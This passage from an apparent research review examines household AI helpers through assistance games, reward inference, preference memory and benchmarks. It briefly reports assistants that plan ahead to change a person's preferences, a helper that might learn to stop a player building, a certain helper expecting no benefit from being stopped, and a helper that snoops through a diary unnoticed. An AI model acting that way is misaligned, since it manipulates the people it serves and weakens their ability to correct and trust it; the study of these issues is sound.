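An assistant that plans at least four evenings ahead scores higher by changing Alice's mind, and she is happier with her dinners by her own later standards. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simplified setting with two possible reward functions, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will influence the person if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

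Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a good reaction immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step has a reason to use it, while one with a longer plan may not.

Under the last answer in the first table, the assistant may act only when every possible Alice thinks the result is at least as good as if it had done nothing. The two Alices disagree about fast food, so the assistant would not intervene. But it could still wash the dishes, since presumably neither Alice would object. This rule might therefore restrict a household helper less than a diet coach.

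This depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is also a difficulty for impact penalties. If Alice can easily order the food herself, an assistant that refuses barely affects what she eats, but if she is ill in bed and depends on it for meals, its refusal determines what she eats.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer about which version of Alice should count, though they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. In their deliberately simple examples, the assistant already knows every reward function Alice might have, but a real assistant would have to learn them.

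Most changes of mind at a dinner table don't raise this problem. When a guest cancels, the earlier wish for two places no longer matters, and the helper can follow the new one. Alice's case is hard because she meant her first request to bind her later self, and because the assistant may have caused the change.

### Lasting preferences and passing wishes

Some wishes apply only to the moment. "No ham today" should expire after lunch, while "I've stopped eating ham" should still apply next week.

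*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a robot's planner to store lasting preferences in a profile of the user and to keep temporary instructions in the current conversation. When a task ends, another program reviews the conversation for lasting facts that the planner missed. If the user revises or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or deletes the old entry.

In one test of this, a robot made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. When it had heard the user's preference in an earlier conversation and then been restarted, it chose all 24 steps correctly. After the user revised the preference, it chose 20 of 24 correctly. Updating a preference therefore seems harder than remembering one, although 24 steps is a small sample. The score also doesn't measure how well the robot separates lasting wishes from temporary ones, which can be hard even for a person, for example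 when someone says "no ham" without explaining why.

PHILIA, the home robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), works similarly. It keeps lasting preferences and instructions in long-term files and records each day's interactions in dated notes, which it can look up later when relevant.

Being able to look back is useful because some patterns end and later return. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes where one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that is usually in the kitchen is more likely to be by the bed. The robot has to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody tells it that anyone is ill.

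They compared robots whose language model could read only its own written summaries with robots that kept a history of where they had seen each object. One of the latter used no language model and just checked the most recent rooms first. All of them adapted during the first illness. The table shows how far the share of correct first guesses fell on the first day of each illness, in percentage points, for objects that had moved to another room:

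| Memory | First illness | Second illness |
|---|---|---|
| Written summaries (two versions) | 51 and 66 | 48 and 63 |
| History of sightings, without a language model | 59 | 31 |
| History of sightings, with a language model | 47 | 25 |
| History and summaries, with a language model | 57 | 29 |

The robots with a history were about twice as good at avoiding a drop the second time, while those with only summaries barely improved. This part of the study covered three simulated homes, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But when Wang and Srivastava deleted the first illness from the memory of the robot without a language model, its improvement disappeared.

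The summaries failed because they recorded where things went but not why. In a larger run with ten homes, the robots wrote 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone was ill. Most gave a time of day or the word "always" instead. When the researchers told one type of robot the cause, a later update removed that cause from the notes in seven of eight runs.

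The experiment tests where people leave things, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. Still, a helper that remembered the first illness could bring a glass of water to the bedside on the first day of the second illness, without being asked again. The drawback is that anyone who read this history could learn that someone in the house had been ill, and when.

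## Does treating the person's reward as unknown recover what the goal leaves out?

Researchers can keep extending a placement goal with a rule about the crystal, a penalty for open drawers or a value for seasoning the sauce. In an assistance game, the helper instead has to infer the person's reward from a set of possible ones. Because a reward can depend on almost anything in the home, this approach could in principle recover most of what a placement goal leaves out, but the helper can only learn preferences that some reward in the set represents.

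### The assistance game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

| Part | Meaning | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Where every plate and glass is |
| *A*<sub>H</sub> | The person's actions | Fetch a fork, take a glass off the table |
| *A*<sub>R</sub> | The helper's actions | Fetch a plate, ask a question, wait |
| *T* | How likely each next state is, given the state and both actions | A plate the helper carries over ends up on the table |
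| *Θ* | The possible reward parameters *θ* | "Lay the table", "load the dishwasher" |
| *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*) | The reward at each step | How much this person likes what just happened |
| *P*<sub>0</sub> | How likely each starting state and *θ* are | This person usually eats at home |
| *γ* | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | Dinner soon is better than dinner later |

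At the start, the person knows *θ*, while the helper knows only how likely each *θ* is. At every step, both see the state and choose an action, and each sees what the other did. They receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected return:

*J* = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> *γ*<sup>t</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>H,t</sub>, *a*<sub>R,t</sub>; *θ*)]

The set *Θ* is the helper's hypothesis space, and its belief *b* gives each *θ* in that space a probability. When the person acts, the helper updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

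*b*′(*θ*) = *b*(*θ*) *π*<sub>H</sub>(*a*<sub>H</sub> | *s*, *θ*) ÷ Σ<sub>θ′</sub> *b*(*θ*′) *π*<sub>H</sub>(*a*<sub>H</sub> | *s*, *θ*′)

Here *π*<sub>H</sub> is the helper's model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with reward *θ* would take that action. In a common version, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value to the person. This version assumes that people usually do what suits them best and rarely do anything much worse.

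Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as possible even if the helper bases its actions only on the current state and this belief, without keeping a record of everything the person has done.

When the helper and the person share a reward, the helper does well if the person gets their coffee, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself. The person has a reason to teach the helper, because they do better when it understands them.

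In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person does that here, the robot infers only that *θ* is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

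### Why an uncertain helper asks, waits and accepts correction

Suppose a helper thinks the person is probably clearing up, but they may be laying the table. Doing the right job saves the person 10 steps, and doing the wrong one costs them 20. A question costs 3 steps, and its answer settles the matter. If *p* is the helper's belief that the person is clearing up, loading the dishwasher has an expected value of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20:

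| Belief in "dishwasher" | Load it now | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 6.7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7 | 0 |

Asking is the best of the three options until the belief reaches 0.9. If the person's next move would settle the matter and waiting for it takes only one step, waiting has a value of 9, which is higher than all three. Designers don't have to tell the helper to ask or wait, because both behaviors follow from the reward it shares with the person.

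The helper can also do useful work before it learns what the person wants. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and others, 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants, and the person is too busy to answer. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make that first and ask about the filling later.

The helper also gains from letting the person stop it. At a belief of 0.89, loading the dishwasher is worth 6.7 if nobody can interrupt. If the person can stop the helper before it does any harm, a wrong guess is worth 0 and the value rises to 0.89 × 10 = 8.9. The gain shrinks as the helper becomes more certain and reaches zero at a belief of 1, so a helper that is certain expects no benefit from being stopped, even when it is wrong.

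### Which wants can the reward include?

The reward in an assistance game is general enough for most of the wants that placement goals leave out, though some need changes to the rest of the game:

| Want | What the game needs |
|---|---|
| A particular glass | A state that tells the glasses apart |
| A certain manner or order | A reward that depends on the helper's actions, and a state that records the earlier steps that matter |
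| The rest of the home left alone | A state that includes objects the task doesn't involve |
| Privacy | Limits on what the helper observes, and a state that records who has learned what |
| Doing some things oneself | A reward that depends on who acts |
| Freedom to change one's mind | Reward parameters that can change |

The original definition is poorly suited to modeling privacy. Both players see the whole state, and *θ* is the only thing the person knows that the helper doesn't, so the helper is assumed to know already what is in the bedside drawer. The definition also keeps *θ* fixed, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues drop.

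### Online Watch-And-Help as a special case

Puig and colleagues describe Online Watch-And-Help as a decision problem with a partly hidden state, but it also fits the assistance-game format, with the 661 goals as *Θ*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model resembles an earlier one by Alan Fern and others, in which only the person's goal is hidden from the helper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the earlier model a special case of their own. They say the main difference is that Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment, and so leaves out the person's reason to teach the helper.

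The 661 goals differ only in which objects go where. None of them penalizes opening a private drawer or rewards leaving the forks for the youngest child.

Suppose two ways of laying the table, *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *τ*<sub>2</sub>, earn the same reward as each other under every *θ* in the set. Then the difference in their expected reward is

Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(*θ*) [*R*(*τ*<sub>1</sub>; *θ*) − *R*(*τ*<sub>2</sub>; *θ*)] = 0

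whatever the helper believes. If one way uses the crystal and the other doesn't, no amount of watching will make the helper prefer the second. The omitted-attributes theorem can therefore apply to an uncertain helper too, because an average of rewards that all omit the crystal still omits it.

### More than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses

A natural response is to make the set of possible rewards much larger. Most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for a game based on Minecraft, in which a player builds a house with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the player can see the design, so the helper has to infer it.

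Let *d*(*s*, *θ*) be the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current state *s* into the design *θ*. The reward at each step is how much *d* falls, so placing a correct block earns 1 and placing an incorrect one loses 1.

A standard learning method called PPO failed here. Most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the design and the player's next actions, then uses these predictions to search ahead, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Both methods helped the same simulated player with houses that were not in the training data:

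| | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also had 16 people each build one house five times. After a practice round, the participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a helper trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human.

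Participants particularly liked how the helper responded to corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the player broke one or two of them, it would break the rest. This is good evidence that a helper can learn from correction even with an enormous number of possible goals.

But every one of those goals is a target arrangement of blocks. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward for an episode is *d* at the start minus *d* at the end. The total doesn't depend on the order of the work, who did it, or how many blocks went up and came down again. If later rewards are discounted, the helper also gains by finishing sooner.

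A player who is looking forward to building the roof has no way to show it, because a roof block earns a reward of 1 whoever places it. The 16 participants also saw the design as a transparent blueprint and had to complete it, so, like the players in Watch-And-Help, they were working towards someone else's goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the helper only for its own blocks, and warned that such a helper might learn to keep the player from building so that it could do the work itself. The shared reward removes that incentive, but it gives the helper no reason to leave the roof for the player.

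A hypothesis space can therefore be very large and still leave out some kinds of wants. Just four rewards could represent "lay the table" and "load the dishwasher", each with and without a wish to keep the heirloom glasses out of use. None of the 10<sup>400</sup> designs includes a wish of that kind.

### The heirloom glass

In an invented example, a helper has put an heirloom glass on the table, and the person takes it off again. The helper considers two goals, "table" and "dishwasher", and gives each a probability of 0.5. For "table", any glass will do. Someone laying the table would rarely remove a glass, so the likelihood of this action is 0.05 under "table" and 0.4 under "dishwasher". The belief in "dishwasher" rises to

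(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

A second helper also considers "table, everyday glasses". It starts with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the likelihood of removing the heirloom under the extra goal is 0.8. The person then sets out an everyday glass. The likelihoods of that action are 0.3 under "table", 0.02 under "dishwasher" and 0.8 under "table, everyday glasses". The beliefs change as follows:

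| | At the start | Heirloom removed | Everyday glass set out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helper with two goals** | | | |
| Table | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Dishwasher | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| **Helper with three goals** | | | |
| Table | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Dishwasher | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Table, everyday glasses | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

The second helper is wrong at first but corrects itself after one more action. The first helper switches to "dishwasher" and then back to "table". Since any glass satisfies "table", it may then put the heirloom out again. Watching for longer can only move its belief between two wrong answers, because a goal outside its set has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood.

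Letting the helper ask questions doesn't recover what the goal leaves out either. The obvious question for the first helper to ask is whether the person is laying the table or clearing it. If the person truthfully answers "laying it," the helper becomes certain that any glass will do.

A low starting probability does much less harm than a starting probability of zero. If the third goal had started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the rest split equally between the other two, its probability would be 0.36 after the same two actions. Setting out another everyday glass would raise it to 0.69.

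### Noticing that nothing fits

The first helper does have a sign that something is wrong. The two actions together have a likelihood of 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, if the goal is "table", and 0.8% if it is "dishwasher". Any exact sequence of actions is unlikely, so low likelihoods alone don't prove much. But if the person chose at random among ten possible actions each time, the likelihood would be 1%, so the helper's best explanation is hardly better than assuming the person acts at random.

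A robot can use this kind of comparison to decide how much to trust its inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) cites *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu et al., 2018) on this problem. When a robot sees an action that none of its hypotheses explains well, it typically loses confidence and does not act. At the dinner table, such a helper would leave the glasses alone.

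In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and others studied how a robot's performance degrades when its model has the wrong features, and how the robot might start to detect this. Features are the properties of the world that the reward depends on. They suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. An obedient helper would keep the heirloom off the table because the person had told it to, even if none of its hypotheses explained why.

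Detecting a poor fit doesn't reveal what is missing. In later work, Bobu and others had people teach a robot arm a new feature by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong, such as just above a laptop, to places where it is weak. This method suits preferences about distance and movement, but it would be much harder to use to teach a robot about a promise that the youngest child can put out the forks.

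Another option is to rely less on guessing the goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues point out that goal inference can fail if the set of candidate goals is wrong or if the helper misjudges how people act. They propose increasing people's "empowerment", roughly their ability to reach many different states. In one illustration, a robot that can't tell which door someone wants opens two that lead to different places. It ignores one door too small for the person and another that leads somewhere already accessible. This avoids acting on a single wrong guess, but a similar helper gave little speedup in Online Watch-And-Help. The approach also wouldn't account for the person's preference to keep one of those doors shut.

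### Letting the set of goals grow

People can also just say what they want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an "open-universe" assistance game, in which the helper's set of goals can grow and shrink during a conversation, so nobody has to list the goals in advance. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then adds "no dairy".

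The GOOD method uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue and remove sets that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares the sets in pairs and picks the likelier one. If a set has *α* points for wins and *β* points for losses, its estimated chance of winning is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). The helper acts on the sets that score well and can ask about the others.

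Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat helpers that had the conversation, or a summary of it, but no explicit list of goals. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring. In a small check, however, their ratings of actions in the shopping and household tests correlated strongly with people's (0.99 and 0.85).

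A separate test shows that this approach is weakest when the model has to come up with the candidate goals itself. The test used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer standing in for the user's true goal. When that answer was among the 20 candidates, the pairwise method picked it every time. When the model had to write 10 candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as when it answered directly without candidates.

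The gap suggests that ranking goals is much easier than thinking of the right one. The helper with two goals in the heirloom example also ranked them without trouble. But the test used small models and quiz questions rather than household wants, so its exact figures are weak evidence of what a current helper could do.

The formal reward also captures less than the conversations do. Each goal in the open-universe game stands for the set of states that satisfy it, and the reward is the number of current goals satisfied. The helper can add "don't get the crystal out" to its list, but the reward can include this only if the state records whether the crystal has been out. Ma and colleagues expect the framework to extend to constraints and other preferences that people can put into words.

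### Don't language models already know about heirlooms?

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about inherited glasses, sleeping babies and children who want to help. A designer could use it to suggest possible wants and give each a sensible starting probability. This is probably the best answer to the problem of a narrow hypothesis space, because the designer no longer has to think of every possible want.

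A language model can also help interpret what people say. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a helper called CLIPS that updates its belief about what the person wants from both their actions and their words. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say what they said under each possible plan. In one example, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper infers from the plates and the request that the person wants three of each.

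In 25 problems set in VirtualHome, this was the average probability that each version gave to the true goal:

| Evidence used | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Words could be even more useful for wants that aren't visible. "Not that one, it was my grandmother's" would settle the heirloom example if the helper had a hypothesis that fit it. But each VirtualHome problem came with a fixed list of 6 to 12 possible goals. The helper also couldn't ask questions, an ability that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding next.

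A model's general knowledge is of little use if its answers have to fit a template like the one in *MindZero*. That knowledge is also about homes in general, and families differ. One family never touches the crystal, while another drinks from it every night because the grandmother always did. The model can suggest both possibilities, but the helper still has to learn which is true of the family it works for.

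### When behavior fits more than one reward

Even if the helper's hypotheses include the right one, watching the person may not be enough to identify it. Suppose someone always walks past the crystal to get the everyday glasses. They may treasure the crystal, or they may dislike it and keep it only out of duty. Each evening's choice of glass is equally likely under both explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged however long the helper watches. But the helper needs to know which explanation is right if the person asks it to clear out the cabinet for a charity shop.

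Other kinds of evidence can sometimes distinguish between the possible rewards. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behavior as choices that reveal something about the reward, including pushing a robot away and switching it off. For example, someone who pushes the robot away from the cabinet gives it evidence that it did not get from months of ordinary dinners.

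Mistakes and habits also make a person's reward hard to infer. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan explains that any behavior could reflect a preference, a bias or both. A person who leaves the cupboards open may like them that way or may just forget to close them. A helper can't tell which without assuming something about how people act.

Another weakness of the standard game is that it assumes the person already knows their own reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the paper Chan looks back on, studies a robot helping someone who is still finding out what they like. Chan's example is food such as durian or cilantro, which people may have to taste before they know whether they like it. The helper then has to track both what the person has learned so far and what they will turn out to want, which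 makes the calculation much larger.

Chan also argues that the set of rewards almost certainly leaves out people's true preferences, and that assistance games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. *AssistanceZero* partly overcomes this difficulty, but only for arrangements of blocks, and the objection about missing preferences still applies to it in full.

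### Wrong models of the person

A helper can also consider the right reward and still misread the evidence, because it uses a model of the person to estimate how likely their actions are under each reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as they could and completed 79% and 82% of a house in the first three minutes, while real players completed 25%. The helpers trained with these two models performed worst when tested across all eight. The best helpers were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players and built at close to human speed.

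Most homes have someone who works less efficiently than a planner would, going back for a forgotten fork or stopping halfway through a task to answer the phone. A helper that expects perfect efficiency could mistake either for a sign of a different goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that a wrong model can also stop a person from correcting the helper. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, both of which start with two stacked blocks. The first shape needs two more at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one.

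Suppose the person wants the first shape, so they put a block at the side. A "literal" robot assumes that the person chooses blocks as if working alone. Someone who wanted the second shape might also start with the side, and would do so half the time. If the robot's belief in the first shape was *b*, it becomes

2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

A belief of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Whenever *b* is below one-third, the pair builds the second shape whatever the person does.

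A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person chooses where to put their block partly for what it will tell the robot. Someone who wanted the second shape would put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, and completes that shape however unlikely it seemed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy in games where the person can signal every goal without losing any reward. The result depends on the person nearly always choosing the best action under this model, and someone making dinner while talking to a guest may not do that.

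*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the person and the helper interact many times. It measures "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair earned and what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. Both totals use the same shared reward, so if that reward covers only placements, a helper could have no regret and still put out the heirloom glasses every night.

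The pragmatic robot has the same weakness. If the person wants a third shape that isn't on its list, it will still interpret a block at the side as a clear request for the first shape.

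## How can a helper be tested on wants that no predicate states?

A helper may work out that the heirloom glasses should stay in the cabinet, but it gets no credit for this on a test that only counts glasses on the table. Researchers need better tests as well as better helpers. Alternatives to predicates can cover more of what people want, but each lacks some of what makes predicates useful.

### The case for predicates

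A program can check a predicate cheaply and applies the same standard to every helper. Predicates can also be hard to satisfy, as the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge showed. Its simulated robots had to complete 100 household activities, each within 1.5 times the average time people took when steering the robot themselves. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines the score for each activity as

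score = goal predicates satisfied at the end ÷ all goal predicates

The ranking uses the average over all 100 activities. For the final results, the organizers ran the top entries on starting layouts that the teams hadn't seen. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the leading scores:

| Team | Average score | Runs that satisfied every predicate |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
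| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its runs, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. That contest had only 50 activities and a longer time limit, so robots have improved quickly, but the best one in 2026 still left more than half of its runs unfinished.

Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, came ninth with a score of 0.446 and full success in 27.3% of runs, both measured on the public layouts. They used a trained policy for most activities and gave 14 to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had practiced them. Astra averaged 0.639 on those 14, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy. The predicates can therefore reveal a large difference between two helpers, but Astra may not be better at housework in general, because the team chose activities where the policy was weak.

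The goals also cover more than placement. The BEHAVIOR Challenge lists opening, pouring, wiping, spraying, attaching, cooking and slicing among the skills its activities require.

Larchenko and colleagues spent about $300 testing the trained policy on 1,000 episodes. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a test of the same size took 18.1 hours on eight GPUs. An Astra episode cost tens of dollars, so 1,000 would cost tens of thousands. Most of that money would go on running the helper, and very little on judging it.

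A test that uses predicates can still be unfair. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) bars teams from running the same layouts repeatedly and submitting the best result for each. The rule matters because IF1001's system averaged 0.613 on the public layouts but would have scored 0.891 if the team had picked its best past result for each one.

The score still depends only on the final state. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticizes it for ignoring the quality and safety of the robot's actions along the way, and proposes counting damage and disruption. For example, Astra occasionally knocked objects out of place, which lowers its score only if a goal predicate mentions those objects.

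In the invented dinner, helper A worked quickly, used the crystal and left five drawers open, while helper B was more careful. Both would score 1 under the BEHAVIOR rule. The tie-breakers are time, distance traveled and hand movement, and all three would probably favor A because it went to the nearest cabinet and didn't stop to close anything.

Researchers can extend what a program checks, as PARTNR does for the order of steps and LIBERO-PeRM does for speed and grip, but someone has to think of each want before it can be added.

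### Simulated people with their own plans

A researcher can have a language model play a person and see how well the helper serves them, without listing every want. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a written profile with scores for five personality traits. Every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, the model proposes an intention that suits the profile, the time and what the person has already done. It then divides the intention into tasks. The helper watches a video of the first task and must work out how to help with the rest. In the evening the simulated person gives feedback, which the helper uses the next day.

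This tests things that a single Watch-And-Help episode can't, such as whether a helper learns one person's habits over several days. However, Ma and colleagues' main measure turns the person's wants back into predicates. In one example, the person wants to "Enjoy a playful and imaginative dinner preparation" and experiment with new recipes. The predicates are ON(food, kitchen electricals), ON(food, table) and ON(kitchen items, table). They match objects by class, as in Watch-And-Help, and none refers to play or experiment.

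The simulated person's feedback also leaves out parts of their personality. Under the prompt, the model should approve any help that serves at least one of the person's tasks, in any sequence. The prompt includes nothing about whether the person would rather have done the task themselves, so a simulated person who loves cooking would probably approve of a helper that took over the part they were looking forward to.

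Ma and colleagues tested in several ways whether their simulated people were lifelike. When 25 participants read a profile and picked that person's day from three options, they were right 76% of the time. This shows that the simulated people differ in recognizable ways, but not that they are realistic. In a more direct check, six real people recorded their intentions for five days. Simulated versions with the same profiles produced intentions much closer to the real ones (a similarity of 0.81) than versions without a profile (0.55).

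The helper also did about as well with real routines as with simulated people. In the easiest setting, with one person in one home, its success rate was 0.505 with simulated people, 0.498 with the recorded routines and 0.488 with real people taking part live. In a short session, the live participants typed what they wanted to do, mostly recalling a typical week. Ma and colleagues suggest this made them more predictable than they would be at home. None of these checks covers how people want to receive help, which placement goals leave out.

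A helper may also do well because it resembles the simulated person. Ma and colleagues used models from the Llama family for both. When they gave the helper a different model, its success rate fell in all four settings, most sharply from 0.439 to 0.362. The replacement was also smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

Simulated people are cheap to run and don't tire of bad help. Unlike a fixed recording, they can also react to it. The researcher can write an unspoken want into a simulated person's profile, such as never using the crystal, and then check whether the helper discovers it. The result would show whether the helper can learn that kind of want, but not how many real people have it.

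### Scenes in which household values conflict

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests what a helper chooses when it can't do everything at once. In one scene, someone has spilled water in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could clean the floor before anyone slips or try to comfort her. The benchmark has 8,707 scenes like this, each with a generated picture, some background and a set of possible actions. The scenes have 59,612 possible actions in total.

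Language models produced almost all of this material, including the reference judgements. For each scene, a model invented the people the robot's decision would affect and wrote each person's reaction to every action, in the first person. A model then read the reactions and named the value each action put first, such as privacy or safety.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, filtered out poor material, and two of the researchers checked about 100 of its decisions at each of four stages. Agreement on individual criteria was high, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 would mean the model and the researchers passed exactly the same samples. The score was only 0.68 on whether a scenario met every criterion. These checks show whether a label fits the invented reactions, but not whether real people would react that way.

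Han and colleagues tested ten models that robotics researchers commonly use. When the models were free to choose, they tended to favor safety and fitting in with people's routines, and several gave privacy low priority. The test has no correct answers, so these leanings don't count as mistakes.

A second test does have correct answers, because the prompt specifies which value to put first. Models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the two conflicted. Choosing at random would have given about 20%. A household could therefore tell a helper to put privacy first and see no effect. Training can help, though. One small model improved from 18% to 78% on the conflicting cases after training on other scenes from the benchmark. The ten models were mostly small, and Han and colleagues left out general-purpose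 models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so these figures may not apply to the strongest helpers.

Once the scenes exist, this test takes little more work to run than a set of multiple-choice questions, although one of the researchers spent about 30 hours reviewing the pictures. It can detect whether a helper gives any weight to privacy, feelings or a person's own decisions. But it is poorly suited to wants specific to one household. Because each scene has to make sense as a single picture, the instructions for writing them rule out "invisible preferences", private memories and earlier agreements as the only reason a choice is hard. So a scene can't depend on a mug having belonged to someone's late father, unless something in the picture marks it as special, or on a promise that the youngest child can put out the forks.

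### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge what a helper did. In principle, given a record of the whole dinner, it could flag problems with the crystal glasses, the noise or the order of the steps, even if no one had written predicates for them. Its input would have to include the fact that the glasses were an heirloom, and the record would have to cover more than the final scene.

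*COOPERA* includes a limited version of this. The model that plays the person receives the true intention and the helper's proposed tasks, and answers yes or no for each task. Its scores differed from those of human raters by about 0.08 on average. Scores based on predicates differed by slightly more, 0.09 to 0.12 depending on the setting.

In the comparison, eight raters each assessed four of 32 episodes. Each episode got only one rating, so the test can't show how often two people would disagree about the same help. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.08 is large.

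Model judges can give scores that are too high. When Han and colleagues first had a model rate samples on a five-point scale, it gave 4 or more in over 85% of cases, so they switched to yes-or-no questions. Ma and colleagues found that model scores were generally higher than predicate scores, especially when the helper served several people in turn.

A more serious problem arises when the judge shares the helper's blind spots. If both give little weight to privacy, the judge may approve when the helper searches the bedside drawer for napkins. Using a judge from another company might not solve this, since Han and colleagues found similar leanings in models from several developers. Researchers can reduce the risk by including episodes with a known fault, such as a search of a private drawer, and measuring how often the judge objects.

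### Ratings by the people who get the help

The person who lives in the home knows things that are not available to a program or a model judge. They can object to the crystal without having mentioned it beforehand, and can say that they enjoyed laying the table less because the helper did most of it. This only works if they have their own reasons for doing the chore. The players who rated helpers in Watch-And-Help had no such reasons because they were following a list.

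People can rate a helper only on what they notice. A helper that reads someone's diary and puts it back may get top marks, so researchers need a record of where the helper went and what it saw. They could show this record to that person before asking for a rating.

Small samples are another difficulty. Suppose ten people try two helpers and seven prefer the one that leaves the crystal alone. If people in general were evenly split, at least seven out of ten would still choose that helper about 17% of the time. A larger study would take up more people's time, and developers can't repeat it for each new version of a helper as they can a simulator test.

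Even a large sample doesn't remove disagreement. Three of the ten people may prefer helper A because they have no crystal or are hungry. Averaging all ten ratings would suggest a mild preference for B that perhaps none of the ten holds. It is more useful to report how many people would reject each helper, and why.

### Weeks in a real home

Some wants appear only over time, as when someone finds that they miss cooking. A test that runs for weeks in a real home could detect any of the wants that placement goals leave out, including changes of mind.

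Ma and colleagues say they did not put a physical robot in a household for several days because of the ethical problems, danger and cost. A study in which ten homes tried two helpers for four weeks each would take 560 robot-days. Ten robots at the price of 1X's NEO would cost about $200,000, not counting wages for people to look after them or compensation for breakages. Larchenko and colleagues could run a simulated test of 100 activities for $300.

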